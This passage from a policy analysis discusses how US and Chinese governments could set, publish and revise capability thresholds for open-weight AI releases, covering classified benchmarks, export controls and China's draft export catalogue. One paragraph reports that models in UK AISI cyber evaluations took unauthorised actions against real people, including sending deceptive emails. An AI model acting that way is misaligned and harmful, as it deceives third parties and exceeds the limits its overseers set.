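The government could publish part of the threshold. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works". The government could also publish the test conditions and the cut-off, much as learner drivers are told which mistakes will fail them but not the exact route of the test.

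For example, the government might announce that it will test a model on 100 secret break-in tasks, allow five attempts at each, and count the model as covered if it completes 50 or more. It could also publish practice tasks of similar difficulty. A company whose model completes 40% of 20 practice tasks would learn little, because the margin of error is about 21 percentage points either way. With 200 practice tasks, the margin falls to about 7 points. If the model's true success rate is 40%, it has about a 3% chance of completing 50 or more of the official tasks.

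Preparing 200 tasks would be expensive. The tasks would eventually leak into training data, so the government would need to replace both the practice tasks and the secret ones.

Outsiders would still have to trust that the secret tasks matched the published description. Liu proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and do not rely on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. But the centres work under contract to the department that contains the NSA, so they may find it easier to resist pressure from developers than from the government.

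UK AISI shows how much an evaluator can publish without giving away its tasks. It has described the size of its simulated network The Last Ones, the number of steps in the attack, the token limits, the costs and each model's results. It also publishes failures in its own testing. Nolan reports that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during UK AISI's cyber evaluations, including sending deceptive emails. The institute also disclosed that it had given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards. The public might never hear of a similar accident in a classified programme.

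CAISI also published five evaluation reports on Chinese open-weight models between January 2025 and August 2026, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026). The US government publishes test results for foreign models that its framework does not cover, but classifies the results that determine which US models the framework covers. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI has published a score above which a developer should keep its weights private, and their joint assessment of Kimi K3 did not include one.

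### What a threshold could trigger in law

Under Executive Order 14409, crossing the threshold leads only to an invitation. Other laws could attach stronger consequences to the same result.

| Consequence | Legal basis | Effect on an open release |
|---|---|---|
| Early access for the government | Executive Order 14409, voluntary | Up to 30 days of testing if the framework is extended to open models and the developer agrees |
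| Compulsory reporting | Defense Production Act, which the Biden administration used | The government learns about the model, but the developer may still publish it |
| Export licence | Commerce Department's export controls | Close to a ban before publication, but much weaker afterwards |
| Purchasing rules | Directives to federal agencies, often copied into contracts | Agencies and contractors avoid the model, but anyone else can download it |
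| Licence or ban on release | A new law from Congress | Could stop a US developer from publishing the weights |

The Commerce Department imposed an export control on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order. It told Anthropic to get a licence before exporting Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States, according to Khawam. The classified benchmark was not due for another seven weeks, so the department acted without waiting for the order's threshold. Anthropic shut both models down worldwide. The government had removed the controls by 9 July, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples with Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026).

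The review is voluntary, but Wilson Sonsini considers any model designated as a covered frontier model a strong candidate for export controls. Developers therefore have a reason not to ask whether a model qualifies, because the answer could be used as evidence for a mandatory restriction.

The June directive was effective because Anthropic ran the models on servers it could control. For a developer that has not yet published its weights, the same requirement would nearly amount to a ban on publishing them, since a public download page cannot check everyone's nationality. An article in Just Security on software exports argues that such controls would destroy the core of open access and do little to prevent misuse at home, and recommends judging open models one by one.

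The directive would mostly come too late if the weights were already public. GLM-5.3's page on Hugging Face recorded about 410,000 downloads in a month. At that rate, if a directive took ten days to prepare, people would have downloaded the model about 137,000 times before it was issued. Commerce could still order the developer and US hosting platforms, the kind of chokepoints Khawam has in mind, to stop distributing the model, but it could not delete copies already downloaded.

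US law on restricting model weights is uncertain. Cheung and Wang (2026) write in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that the US government has no legal tool for controlling them. The January 2025 export rule exempted published weights, and the government rescinded it before companies had to comply. Cheung and Wang also cite Chinese legal scholars who believe that uploading weights to Hugging Face counts as publication under US law, which would allow the weights to spread freely. The June directive shows that Commerce can act against a named company without a general rule. It is less clear whether a similar directive could lawfully stop a US developer from publishing weights.

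Congress could decide who sets the threshold and whether it is public. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would put oversight of advanced AI in a civilian-led federal framework. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, argues that this work belongs in an agency where people can see and question it.

### China's published draft

China has been considering its own limits on open release. According to CNAS, its commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models, even by barring public release. Officials also raised the idea of treating the theft or leakage of AI technology as a national security offence.

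Chinese scholars had already proposed ways to sort models. Cheung and Wang report that Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers at a court roundtable in May. Developers would register basic open-source technology with a regulator. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls. Technology central to national security would generally stay closed.

Another scholar, Huang Li, would ban the publication of any weights that someone could use to find system vulnerabilities or work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons. Read literally, the ban would cover almost every good coding model, because finding flaws is part of programming. As Cheung and Wang describe it, Huang's rule lists the dangerous abilities but gives no test conditions or cut-off.

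On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the country's catalogue of controlled exports. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. It would prohibit exports of 14 of the 40 and restrict the other 26, which companies could export only with a licence. The prohibited group would include core technologies of large models trained on sensitive national data. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would also prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering vulnerabilities.

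The draft sorts technologies by what they do or how developers made them, without using test scores. This method suits a specialised hacking tool better than a general model. GLM-5.3 writes ordinary software and also finds vulnerabilities, so it is unclear whether an entry for vulnerability discovery would cover it.

The draft would also leave some digital services outside the controls on large models, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026), whereas the US directive restricted access to a hosted service. If the final catalogue counts posting weights online as an export, China's controls could be stricter for open models than for hosted ones.

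CNAS considers the draft a sign that China may be moving away from open weights. China's government calls it a routine revision, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). There is little evidence of such a move so far. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, less than three weeks after the draft appeared. In August, Webster noted in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that observers had been predicting a more closed approach since January 2025, yet releases had continued.

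China's process is more open than the American one in one respect, because companies can read the proposed categories before they become final. But a developer may not be able to tell which category its model belongs to. The US government may have a precise cut-off, but developers and the public cannot see it.

### How often the threshold should move

The US order tells departments to "develop and maintain" the benchmark but sets no schedule for reviewing it. China first issued its catalogue in 2001 and revised it in 2008, 2020 and 2023, and CGTN (2025) reported a further revision in July 2025. The gaps between revisions have shortened from twelve years to little more than one. Even the shortest gap is long for AI, since Z.ai more than doubled its score on a hacking benchmark in about two months.

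The lag between closed and open models roughly limits how long a review can take. If a closed model gains a new kind of hacking ability the day after a review, officials may not consider it until the next one, and then they need time to decide. The longest delay is therefore the time between reviews plus the time needed to decide.

| Time between reviews | Time to decide | Longest delay | Compared with a lag of four to seven months |
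|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 month | 4 months | Just in time, even for the shortest lag |
| 6 months | 1 month | 7 months | In time only for the longest lag |
| 12 months | 3 months | 15 months | Too late by 8 to 11 months |

Quarterly reviews would be hard on developers if each one changed the cut-off, because a model that takes six months to train could face two changes before it was finished. But evaluators could replace leaked or outdated tasks with new ones of the same difficulty, which would keep the cut-off at the same level of ability. The cut-off would then change only when officials decided to allow more or less danger.

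Different people should make these two kinds of revision. Choosing tasks of equal difficulty is technical work for an institute such as CAISI or for the NSA's own testers, but allowing more danger is a political choice because test results cannot determine how much harm the public should accept.

### Who may change it

The NSA director knows about threats that a civilian agency may not and can act quickly, which is an advantage when open models are only months behind. But the director can also change a classified threshold without explaining why or even disclosing the change. Public rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a proposal and considers comments before deciding, can be too slow. If it takes nine months, open models may already have the ability the rule is meant to address.

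A government could combine the two methods by letting the NSA director tighten the threshold immediately. The change would expire after, say, 120 days unless a civilian agency confirmed it and published its reasons, so a mistaken restriction would last about four months at most. Loosening the threshold should take longer, because a developer could publish weights the day it is loosened and nobody could recall them.

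Officials also need to be able to raise the threshold. Suppose it is 50 and a foreign company publishes an open model that scores 60. Releasing a US model that scores 55 would then add little danger of the kind the test measures, but the threshold would still block it. The developer can point this out and ask for a change if the threshold is public. If it is secret, the developer may not know that an outdated threshold is blocking the release, and officials have little reason to revisit it.

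Officials may also change the threshold while a developer is preparing to publish. For example, they might lower it from 50 to 40 a week before the planned release of a model that scores 45. Applying the old threshold would be fairer to the developer, which planned around it, but would allow the permanent release of a model that officials now consider too dangerous. Applying the new one would prevent the open release, though the developer could still offer a hosted service and ask for another review later.
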